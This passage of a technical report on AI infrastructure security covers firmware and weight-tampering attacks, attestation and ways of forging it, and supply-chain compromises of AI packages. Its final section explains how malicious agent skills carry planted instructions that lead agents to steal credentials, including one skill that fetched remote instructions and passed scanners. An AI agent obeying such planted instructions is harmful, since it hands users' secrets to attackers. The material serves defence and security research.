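where the vector v responds to the model's internal pattern for a chosen subject and u pushes the output towards a new answer. Inputs about other subjects hardly overlap with v, so the model treats them almost as before. A general accuracy test would probably miss the change. The file on disk also stays the same, so its hash still matches. The test needed no firmware at all.

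NVIDIA worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), but an NVIDIA spokesperson told reporters that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory protection blocks such attacks. The claim about memory protection is partly right. Servers can restrict which areas of memory each device may use, and Moore confirms that this can stop a BMC from reaching the main memory. But firmware sets up the restriction when the server starts, and Moore describes ways for a compromised BMC to restart the server without it on some Supermicro boards. Full memory access on those boards was "very close" but not finished, according to the slides.

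何 reports that two independent hardware experts endorsed Eclypsium's findings and that the company briefed CISA and the US National Security Agency. The experts' endorsement is weaker evidence than a replication would be. The study is good evidence that someone who already controls the host can steer a model, but it does not show how often anyone gains that control.

### Bit flips in graphics memory

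Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, groups attacks on graphics memory with firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips, but these threats need different defences. In *GPUHammer* (2025), University of Toronto researchers attacked a machine that was in use and had only genuine parts. They ran their own program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics processor that was also running an image classifier. The program accessed certain rows of memory so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows lost their charge and changed value. One flipped bit cut the classifier's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the same as random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

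Flipping a single bit can have a large effect if the bit is in a weight's exponent, the part of a stored number that HAMLOCK's payload circuit also changes. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. That weight then dominates every calculation that uses it.

The operator would notice this sabotage quickly, whereas Eclypsium changed chosen answers and left the model looking normal. The Toronto attacker also had much less control. It could flip only the few bits that happened to be weak, and it had to share the graphics processor with its victim.

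Error-correcting memory is an effective defence against single bit flips. When the processor writes a block of data, the memory controller also stores check bits computed from it. When the block is read, the controller recomputes the check bits and uses the pattern of mismatches to find and restore the flipped bit. The usual codes correct one flipped bit per block and detect two, but three or more can go undetected. Data-centre processors generally have error correction switched on, but the A6000 did not by default, and turning it on reduced speed by up to 10 per cent and used about 6 per cent of the memory.

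Error correction does not protect against the attack in Eclypsium's study. When malicious software writes a new weight, the controller computes new check bits for it, so the altered weight reads back as correct.

### Comparing firmware with a known-good copy

The main way to find altered firmware is to read it out of the device and compare it with the maker's release. A hash of the chip's entire contents will rarely match, because the chip also stores settings, serial numbers and logs that differ between machines. A scanner therefore separates the fixed code from the changing data, hashes each piece of code and looks up the results in a library of known releases. Code that has no match may be malicious, or it may come from a release missing from the library.

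A malicious image that the maker has signed and released will match, as the SolarWinds update would have done. An old, genuine version with a known flaw will also match, and an attacker can install it to break in again. The scanner should therefore check that the version is current as well as genuine.

Another weakness is that scanners usually rely on the device to supply a copy of its own firmware. Firmware that can fake an upgrade, as iLOBleed did, could also supply a clean copy in place of the tampered one. A technician can avoid this by reading the flash chip directly with separate equipment, but that means opening the server. Attestation, in which protected hardware signs a report of the code a device has loaded, is meant to provide the same assurance remotely.

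Some parts have no reference firmware for comparison, because the maker publishes no firmware files or a cloud company uses its own version. Encryption also makes the code harder to study. Moore could fully unpack only 168 of the 282 firmware versions in the project.

Malicious code can also sit outside the firmware image. Moore found that one maker's BMCs accepted an altered settings backup that ran code every time the device started. A reset did not remove the code. Because the firmware never changed, a scanner that skips the settings would miss it.

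### What firmware security products can show

Eclypsium and Binarly sell tools for examining firmware, and there is good outside evidence that their researchers are skilled. CISA confirmed that attackers were using the MegaRAC flaw Eclypsium found. After Supermicro patched an earlier flaw, Binarly examined the rest of the code and found two more, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, which let altered firmware pass the board's signature check. Moore lists work by both companies among the notable BMC research of the past decade.

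Recognising altered firmware on a customer's server is a different task from finding a flaw in the laboratory, and the evidence for it consists mostly of the companies' own descriptions. Eclypsium sensibly recommends continuous firmware monitoring and approved baselines for graphics processors, but it also sells what it recommends. Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* claims that its product provides the visibility needed to defend military AI networks, but no published figure for missed or false detections supports this claim. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) goes too far when it says that compromised firmware makes higher-level controls completely ineffective, because a company that sends the same questions to a model on a second, unrelated machine could still notice different answers.

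Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a sensor that links each job on a graphics processor to the Python code that started it. They report that the sensor detected their own attack, while tools that monitor only the main processor missed it. Their method for detecting the changed weights themselves is still in development.

runZero also sells security software, but its BMC scanner, OOBscan, is free and open source, so outsiders can check how it works. It looks for exposed devices and known weaknesses. A clean result does not mean that nobody has altered the firmware.

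### Restoring a server

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018) describe a device that can largely repair itself. It accepts only updates signed by its maker, checks its firmware for unauthorised changes, and restores a clean copy from protected storage if the check fails. Each function depends on a small piece of code or hardware that an attacker must not be able to change. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers, signs its BMC firmware for this reason and extends the checks to the first device that receives power.

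The Supermicro flaws show how signature checks can fail. If the check accepts an altered image, the device installs it and treats it as genuine. Moore found weak checks in several makers' update or restore functions, including one that read its verification key from a file an attacker could replace.

An owner who suspects that a BMC has been tampered with should not rely on the BMC's own update function. A technician can instead switch off the server, attach an external programmer to the flash chip, save the old contents as evidence, write a clean image and read it back to confirm. If the board has a backup chip, both chips need this treatment. If each server takes 20 minutes, one person would need more than eight working weeks to treat the BMCs in 1,000 servers. That estimate excludes graphics processors, network cards and drives, which have their own memory, some of it inside chips that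 an external programmer cannot reach.

The clean image should be current, or the attacker can return through the same flaw. Installing new firmware does not replace weak passwords. Moore found 694 HPE controllers that still used their factory password, and 269 of them were running the last firmware that HPE released for that model.

Rented servers need cleaning between customers because a customer with full control of a server may be able to leave altered firmware for the next customer. In its *Cloudborne* research (2019), Eclypsium rented a physical server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC firmware, added a user account and returned the server. When Eclypsium rented the same server later, the account was gone but the altered firmware was still there. IBM responded by rewriting all BMC firmware before providing a server to another customer.

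OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) shows that the risk remains. It describes a flaw in Ironic, software that cloud operators use to allocate whole physical machines. A user allowed to set up a machine could exploit the flaw to send commands to its BMC. A provider should therefore block customers' access to the BMC as well as rewrite the firmware after each rental. Customers can ask which components' firmware is rewritten, since a provider that restores only the BMC could still pass on a network card with altered firmware.

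Scrapping hardware makes sense when the owner has no clean firmware image or cannot write to the chip from outside. The owner of an AI server may need to replace only the main board, which costs far less than a set of graphics processors. The owner should destroy the suspect flash chips before disposing of the board, because a recycler may otherwise sell them as new with the malicious firmware still inside.

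## Proving a machine's state by attestation

Attestation lets a customer check a server's firmware without opening the machine. The server produces a signed report of the code it has loaded, and another machine compares the report with a list of known-good values. The bank in the earlier example could use these reports to decide which rented servers may handle its customers' messages.

### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

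A server starts in stages. A small program fixed in a chip loads a larger one, which loads the next, until the operating system is running. With secure boot, each stage checks the digital signature of the next and runs it only if the signature is valid. With measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one and stores it in protected hardware before running it. Measured boot doesn't block any code, so a server with malicious start-up code starts normally, but the hash of that code is recorded. Attestation means signing this record with a key that only the hardware holds and sending it to someone else.

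Secure boot blocks unsigned code immediately and without help from another machine, but it may accept an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw. A measured record shows which version ran. Attestation could also expose altered firmware that gets past a faulty signature check like Supermicro's, because the firmware's hash would match no known release. This works only if intact code measured the altered firmware before it ran.

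### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the bank runs a checking program, called a verifier, and wants to know whether a rented server is sound.

1. Before the server was sold, the maker of its security chip gave the chip a secret key and issued a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, code fixed in the hardware hashes the first piece of firmware. That firmware hashes the next stage before running it, and so on up to the operating system and sometimes the bank's own program.
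3. The chip adds each hash, called a measurement, to a register.
4. The verifier sends the server a fresh random number, called a challenge.
5. The chip signs the register's value together with the challenge. The server returns the result with the certificate and a list of the separate measurements.
6. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge. It recalculates the register from the list and looks up each measurement among the reference values that the makers have published.
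7. If everything matches, the bank sends the server the key that decrypts its data. If not, it sends nothing and investigates.

The chip updates the register by the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. By the time a malicious program gains control, the previous stage has already recorded its hash. To hide, the program would have to find a further measurement that brings the register to the expected value, which takes around 2²⁵⁶ attempts with a 256-bit hash. Restarting the server clears the register, but the server then measures the malicious program again.

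The challenge stops an attacker from reusing a report that the server made before the attack, because that report contains an old number. The list of measurements reduces the number of reference values the verifier needs. If a server has six pieces of firmware and three acceptable versions of each, the register can have 729 correct final values, but the verifier needs only 18 reference measurements.

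Nothing measures the first code that runs, so an attacker who altered it could make it record the hash of genuine firmware and then load something else. Makers therefore put this code in read-only memory inside the chip, where it forms part of the root of trust.

How much an attestation report covers depends on the system. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected programs across many servers, the report covers the firmware, the operating system and the customer's own programs.

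### Where the key comes from

An attacker who has the secret key can sign any report. *ZTEE*, an article by the Ethereum technology company Flashbots, compares several ways of creating the key. In key injection, a common method, someone generates the key outside the chip and then writes it in. Flashbots rejects this method because that person can keep a copy. A chip can also generate its own key from electrical noise and store it by blowing fuses inside it. Nobody outside has to see the key, but blown fuses are relatively large, so they are hard to protect from someone who opens the chip.

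A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives the key from random variations in manufacturing. One common type uses memory cells, each of which settles at 0 or 1 at power-on because of tiny mismatches between its transistors. Most cells settle the same way every time, but some don't, so the PUF needs error correction. Without correction, if each of 256 bits had a 5 per cent chance of coming out differently, the chip would reproduce all of them in only 0.95²⁵⁶ of its starts, or about two in a million.

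A chip with a PUF doesn't need to store the key while switched off. Flashbots also says that opening the chip would disturb the structure and destroy the key, though this depends on how well the designers have built it. Flashbots favours combining a PUF with a random number generator. If the chip generates its key only after reaching the operator, nobody who handled it earlier can have copied the key.

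As many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and delivery, according to Flashbots. Anyone who copied the chip's key could impersonate it from any computer. The customer must also trust the certificate service not to certify keys that belong to no real chip.

Identity keys also help detect counterfeits. A cloned chip has no certified key, and a relabelled chip's certificate can reveal its true model. A recycled chip would pass an identity check because its key is genuine.

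### The main building blocks

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor that holds the registers and signs their values. It can be a separate chip on the main board or firmware inside the main processor. It records the measurements it receives but cannot check whether the software that sent them reported them accurately. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a flaw in the published sample code on which makers base their TPM firmware. An ordinary program could exploit the flaw to read data stored in the TPM or perhaps stop the TPM from working. AMD believes the firmware TPMs on its own platforms have the same flaw.

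The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a method for devices that are too small or cheap to include a TPM. Each stage of the start-up combines its secret with a hash of the next stage and passes on only the result:

next secret = H(current secret ‖ hash of next stage)

Altered code therefore receives a different secret than genuine code would, so it cannot produce the right signatures even if it misreports its own hash.

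*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains a related method that AMD uses in its server processors. Each processor has a secret root seed, and each layer of its firmware has a security version from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the secret for version *v* is the root seed hashed 255 − *v* times, so the seed is hashed 235 times for version 20 and 234 times for version 21. Someone who breaks into version 20 can hash its secret again to get the secret for version 19, but cannot reverse a hash to get the secret for version 21. An update should therefore lock out an attacker who has stolen an old secret.

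The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standard defines messages that one server component can use to request another's certificate and signed measurements. A BMC that used SPDM could check a new network card before trusting it, instead of trusting any connected component.

Caliptra and OpenTitan are open designs for roots of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra as a block that chip designers can build into larger data-centre chips, and it derives its keys by the DICE method. OpenTitan, managed by the non-profit lowRISC with partners including Google, began as a design for a complete security chip. Outsiders can search the published code for mistakes and hidden functions, but Flashbots notes that OpenTitan has not published all its design files. Foundries keep their manufacturing details secret, so a chip made with a modern process usually cannot have a public layout.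 Even a complete public design would not prove that the factory had followed it.

### How AI accelerators attest

AI accelerators mostly attest as part of confidential computing, which combines attestation with encrypted memory. A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer, under a program called a hypervisor. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has. Intel's version for whole virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

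A graphics processor needs its own report because the main processor's report doesn't cover it. On a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics processors, the customer receives a TDX report on the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report on the graphics processor. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the graphics processor releases the session keys only after the whole chain of reports has passed. The server then encrypts data moving between the main and graphics processors and from one graphics processor to another.

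The previous generation, NVIDIA's H100, protects less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that it encrypts traffic to and from the main processor, but not its own memory or its direct links to other H100s. In September 2025, NVIDIA's accelerators were the only ones of this kind coming into large-scale use. *EnclaveX* (2026) also lists processors from the British company Graphcore. Most designs work similarly. *BOLT* (2025) describes a general procedure in which the maker either burns the attestation key into the accelerator or has the accelerator derive it from its root of trust.

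This isolation should make an attack like Eclypsium's harder, because an attacker who controls only the hypervisor cannot write to the protected memory that holds the model's weights. It would not stop a malicious package that the bank had installed inside the virtual machine, like the Python module in Stojaczyk and Tinoco's test. A report on the code loaded at startup would also not show that a program had changed the weights later.

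### What a valid report proves

A valid report shows that someone with the chip's secret key signed those measurements after receiving the challenge. If the key has stayed in the chip and the root of trust works correctly, the server started with the listed code. The bank can then rule out many firmware attacks, including an altered boot program and an outdated version that it does not accept.

An attestation report does not show that the listed code is harmless, since the maker's own reference values would have included the hash of the malicious SolarWinds update. It also does not show that the chip is free of hidden functions, because a chip would still pass if its maker had built one in.

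A server can have genuine firmware but a main processor that contains a Trojan like A2, the tiny analogue circuit that gives an ordinary program full privileges. The fixed start-up code hashes the firmware and gets the correct value. The later stages are also genuine, so the register ends at the expected value. The identity key is real and the signature is valid, so the bank admits the server. An attacker with an ordinary account then runs the program that charges the Trojan's capacitor and takes over the machine. Every step of the attestation works correctly, but it misses the Trojan because the server measures only its software.

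A Trojan in the security hardware could do more harm, because it could leak the identity key or replace the measurements before the chip signs them. If a chip created its identity key with the random number generator that Becker and colleagues weakened, an attacker who knew the fixed bits could try all the remaining outputs and test each resulting key against the chip's public key.

Confidence that a chip contains no Trojan therefore has to come from inspecting the design and the silicon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how states could check each other's use of AI chips. It lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into the chips, and includes matching a scanned layout to its design code among its open research problems.

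### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

A chip without a Trojan can still produce a false report if someone tampers with the hardware around it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built several interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its slot. An attacker needs brief physical access to install one and must also control the server's software.

| Attack | Disclosed | Memory it works on | Cost of the device | What the device does |
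|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 (older servers) | About $50 | Redirects memory accesses to other addresses |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 (current servers) | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 (current servers) | $159 in parts | Makes the memory ignore chosen writes |

Server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so someone watching the traffic can recognise repeated values. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used these repetitions to extract an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date. With that key they could sign any report. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and ran graphics workloads without protection while appearing to have it. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted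 a signing key from inside a protected virtual machine.

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attack takes three minutes, according to a report that Schneier (2025) quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

The DDRop attack instead exploits the processor's inability to check whether encrypted memory is current. Old data still decrypts correctly, so if the interposer discards a write, the processor later reads the old value without detecting the error. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows that this weakness affects Intel TDX, Intel's Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. On TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one. Intel's system then signed a valid report containing the false measurement, so a virtual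 machine with a backdoor could pass as the one the customer expected.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that they also read the memory of another customer's virtual machine, but only in TDX's default mode. An optional mode with stronger integrity checks prevents that part of the attack but not the forged measurement, because attackers who change their own virtual machine work under that machine's encryption key.

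Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption method of existing processors with an update. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it.

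The makers stated this limit before the attacks, and encrypting large amounts of memory with stronger protection is difficult. But confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention contractors, legal compulsion and tampering during transport, when someone could fit an interposer or swap in an altered memory module. The risk depends mostly on who owns the machine. At a large cloud company with guarded buildings, an attacker probably needs both an insider with physical access and control of the hypervisor, whereas a small provider renting out its own servers already has both.

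Customers can therefore ask where a server is as well as what it runs. *TEE.fail* reports that some services now check that a processor is in a known data centre, or accept only listed processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) develops such a check for confidential virtual machines. Intel suggests that server owners identify the platform certificates they hold, so that customers know who is responsible for a machine's physical security. These measures are sensible, but they again require some of the trust in the provider that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. A visual inspection could also reveal an interposer, though probably not a well-made replacement module with the same circuit inside.

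### Forging reports without touching the server

Two attacks on AMD SEV-SNP need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls the hypervisor can redirect some of the security processor's memory traffic to another device. The security processor's start-up checks still pass, but important memory protections are never set up. The attacker can then read or change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports.

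Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from a third-generation AMD EPYC (Milan) server processor. AMD derives every version secret in its chain from this seed, so they could forge a report for any firmware version, including ones they had never run. Their attack starts by installing old, flawed firmware, which they note an attacker can do through the BMC. A weakly protected BMC can therefore undermine attestation even on a server whose main processor has no planted circuit.

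In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, its reply to the first step of the attack, AMD says that it fixed the flaw in 2021 and that the step is impossible on modern firmware. The fix helps only if the attacker cannot reinstall the old firmware, and Shen and Qin assume that an attacker who controls the server can. Once the seed has leaked, a report from that processor showing fully updated firmware proves nothing. Shen and Qin demonstrated the extraction only on the Milan generation.

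### Packages that resist probing

An attacker with laboratory equipment can also target the chip itself. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser microscope aimed at the back of a chip can pick up signals from the transistors on the other side. Researchers have used this technique on older AMD programmable chips. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker could recover the chip's configuration even though it is stored encrypted. AMD considers the attack outside the chips' threat model. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* recommends tamper-evident enclosures or coatings for customers at higher risk.

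In a November 2026 press release, published by TechPowerUp as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD announced chips with a second piece of silicon, containing sensors, bonded over the entire back. The chip will not start if someone has damaged or removed this layer. Other sensors monitor for sudden voltage changes, which attackers use to make a chip skip a security check.

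The design should make it harder to read secrets with a laser, cause faults from the back of the chip or cut into the circuit. It would not stop DDRop or TEE.fail, because both attacks use an interposer outside the package. It also cannot detect a Trojan that the foundry put in the main chip, or malicious code with a valid signature. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, AMD described another chip family whose memory encryption uses rolling counters, according to ServeTheHome. A counter that changes with every write can be used to detect old data, a check that DDRop's targets lack.

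The backside protection is so far only AMD's claim, since customers will not receive samples until the second half of 2027. Production should start in 2028. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the target markets as defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology. The chips can run AI models, but they are programmable devices for specialised equipment, not the graphics processors used in large AI clusters.

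### Restoring trust after a failure

When firmware has a flaw, the maker releases a fixed version and customers update their reference values. They also have to remove the old values, or a server with the flaw will still pass. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists the fixed version for each processor and a bit in the platform information that goes with the fix. Customers need the bit because the fix for one processor family left the boot loader's version number unchanged, so a customer who checked only that number could not tell a repaired server from an unrepaired one.

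If a data centre takes two weeks to update its servers, removing the old values on the first day will make the verifier reject most of the servers. Operators can set a deadline and withhold the most sensitive data from servers that are not yet updated.

If one version's secret leaks, AMD's hash chain should limit the damage, because newer firmware has a secret that the attacker cannot calculate. If a processor's root seed leaks, an update cannot help, because the seed is permanent. The maker or the customer has to revoke that processor's certificate, and every verifier has to check the list of revoked certificates. The owner then has to replace the processor. The bank should also change any keys it sent to the server and assume that an attacker has copied the data.

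A forged report looks exactly like a real one, so the processor that leaked its key can be hard to identify. The same identity appearing in two places at once would be a warning sign. Accepting only processors on a list would also limit the damage, because a key stolen from any other machine would be useless.

The worst case is theft of the maker's root key, which sits at the top of the certificate chain. A thief could certify a key made on a laptop as belonging to a genuine processor. Customers would have to reject every report that depended on that root key until the maker created a new root key and issued new certificates. AMD distributes its certificates online, so it could in principle reissue them from its records without replacing the processors. The key that secure boot uses to check firmware is harder to replace, because makers often fix it, or a hash of it, in the chip. If the matching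 private key leaked and the chip had no spare key, an attacker could sign firmware that the chip would always accept, and the owner would have to replace the hardware. None of the attacks described here exposed a maker's root key.

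## Malicious code in AI software packages

Attestation can show that a server started with the right firmware, but much of the software that an AI program loads afterwards comes from outside developers. A malicious package runs with the same access as the program that loads it, so an attacker who uses one doesn't need to plant a chip or alter firmware.

### How a package reaches an AI system

Suppose a developer at the bank writes a program that sends customers' questions to a language model. The developer lists the packages the program needs, and an installer such as pip downloads them from a registry, a public collection that almost anyone can upload to. The main registries are the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python and npm for JavaScript. The installer also downloads any other packages that the listed ones depend on.

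Whenever a program's code changes, a build system usually starts a temporary machine that installs the packages, tests the program and packs it into a container image, a copy of the program with everything it needs to run. Package makers use similar systems, called release pipelines, to build, sign and upload each new version. Both kinds of system hold passwords and keys for private code, cloud servers and registries, which malware running inside them can steal.

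### Four kinds of package attack

In the simplest attack, the attacker uploads a package whose name is one letter away from a popular one and waits for developers to mistype it. A newer version exploits coding models, which sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malware. This is called slopsquatting, a term Andrew Nesbitt defines in a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. Developers can avoid both attacks by checking a package's name, age and history before installing it.

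That check doesn't help when an attacker hijacks a maintainer's account, because the package is the one the developer wanted. In March 2026, attackers deceived a maintainer of Axios, an npm package with 101 million weekly downloads, and published two versions that brought in malware. Neither version had a matching release in the project's public source code repository on GitHub, which was a clue to the tampering.

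If the attacker hijacks the release pipeline instead, the project's own system builds and signs the malware, much as in the SolarWinds case. Willison also summarises Filippo Valsorda's survey of 18 open-source projects hijacked in 2024 and 2025. Five cases began with phishing and about five with stolen long-lived credentials. In four, attackers exploited build systems that outsiders could trigger. Three happened after a project was handed over to someone untrustworthy, and one involved an expired web domain.

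### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

The LiteLLM library can also run as a gateway, a server that passes a company's requests to more than 100 language models. The cloud security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36 per cent of the cloud environments in its data (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026).

On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM published a settings file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, replaced the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, according to the company's account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026).

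On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a GitHub token, a string that software uses in place of a password. The tool needed only permission to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights. It also bypassed the second login check that GitHub normally requires for sensitive actions. The attacker then made LiteLLM's build system send out the secrets it held, including two engineers' tokens, in two runs and deleted the records of both minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

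Eleven days later, the attacker tried to make the release pipeline build from a repository called Berri-AI instead of the genuine BerriAI. The change failed to get approval, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection and made the change directly. A release normally also needs approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the company had let any two engineers start and approve releases to ship fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the office-device rule anyway.

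The pipeline published LiteLLM 1.107.0 to PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October and released container images seven minutes later. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found three added files. Python loads two of them every time it starts, so the malware ran even with programs that never used LiteLLM. One part of the malware collected server login keys, cloud credentials, build-system secrets, browser passwords, tokens for AI tools, and the model providers' keys stored in the gateway's database. The other part ran in the background. Every hour, it repeated the theft and ran any new code the attacker supplied.

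A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the malicious release 27 minutes after it was published. LiteLLM found out shortly before 13:00, PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, and LiteLLM had removed the images by 14:20. The package was available for 1 hour 44 minutes and the images for 2 hours 34 minutes. A build that installed the latest version once a day, at a random time, had about a 7 per cent chance of getting the malicious package, and one that did so every hour was certain to get it.

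Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably lower, because one build system can download a package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when the article appeared on 26 October.

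### Why gateways attract attackers

*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) explains that a gateway stores a company's keys for all its model providers in one place, so a single break-in can expose every account. Criminals can use the keys to run models at the victim's expense, a practice called LLMjacking. Jensen and Wang found that the October attacker searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for such keys. All questions and answers also pass through the gateway, so someone who controls it could read or change them.

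Attackers can easily enter many gateways without a malicious release. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

### An earlier compromise of the same package

Attackers compromised Trivy, an open-source security scanner used in LiteLLM's build process, and used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. On 24 March 2026, they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy through npm and tools from the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM and, three days later, to the telnyx package.

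PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives an exposure of 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads, while LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) gives an exposure of about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI runs the registry and published its timeline from upload to quarantine.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments, fewer stored secrets and signed records of how each release was made. These measures make it harder to steal a publishing password and upload a file from elsewhere, as the attackers did in March. But in October the attacker controlled the project's GitHub organisation, so, according to LiteLLM, the pipeline itself "built, signed and published" the malware. Investigators later linked the March campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two alleged members. LiteLLM's account does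 not identify the October attacker.

Malware that runs when Python starts has since appeared in another AI package, Microsoft's agent-framework. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two November releases stole credentials for the Azure cloud service and GitHub's build system.

### The Shai-Hulud worm

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads itself. It steals publishing credentials and uses them to infect more packages, whose users then lose their own credentials. On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud in malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the Python library of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* advised anyone who had installed and loaded the malicious version of that library to treat every secret on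 the machine as stolen. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use the library.

### When instructions are the malware

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as editing files or running commands. Users can extend an agent with skills, which are text files that explain how to do a particular task and sometimes include code. A malicious skill can contain instructions to find the user's passwords and send them to an attacker, and the agent may follow them using the access the user has already given it. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that installing such a skill can give its author complete control over the agent's identity. It also cites Bitdefender Labs, which found that about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed for the agent OpenClaw in early 2026 were malicious.

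In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described cloned skills on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The clones were harmless at first. After they had gained many downloads, the attackers added instructions to collect server keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The install counter for one family of skills passed 1.7 million, but Zenity could not say how many people lost credentials.

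Defenders spotted one ordinary package with malicious code from the same actor in under two hours and another within an hour. The skills, by contrast, were among the registry's trending entries on 11 July, and one family was still trending on 1 August.

Checking skills is difficult because the dangerous part may not be in the file. In a test in June, the security company AIR published a harmless skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web page. The skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR later changed the page, and a hash of the skill file would not have revealed the change. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's claim that the skill reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's submission and review on GitHub, but the number of agents comes from AIR, which sells security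 products.

### What each defence would have done

The table applies six common defences to a company that used LiteLLM in October.

| Defence | Likely effect on version 1.107.0 | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions and hashes | Keeps it out | Someone updates the list while the release is available |
| Three-day wait before installing new releases | Keeps it out | Container images, which pip does not install |
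| Behavioural scanning, which runs a package in a sealed machine and watches it | Probably sees it reading credentials | Malware that waits, or recognises the test machine |
| Private mirror of approved packages | Keeps it out if someone must approve each version | A mirror that copies new releases automatically |
| Isolated builds, without secrets or open internet access | Prevents theft from the build machine | The malware runs again on the live server |
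| Credentials that expire after an hour | Makes many stolen keys useless before the attacker tests them | The malware steals fresh keys every hour |

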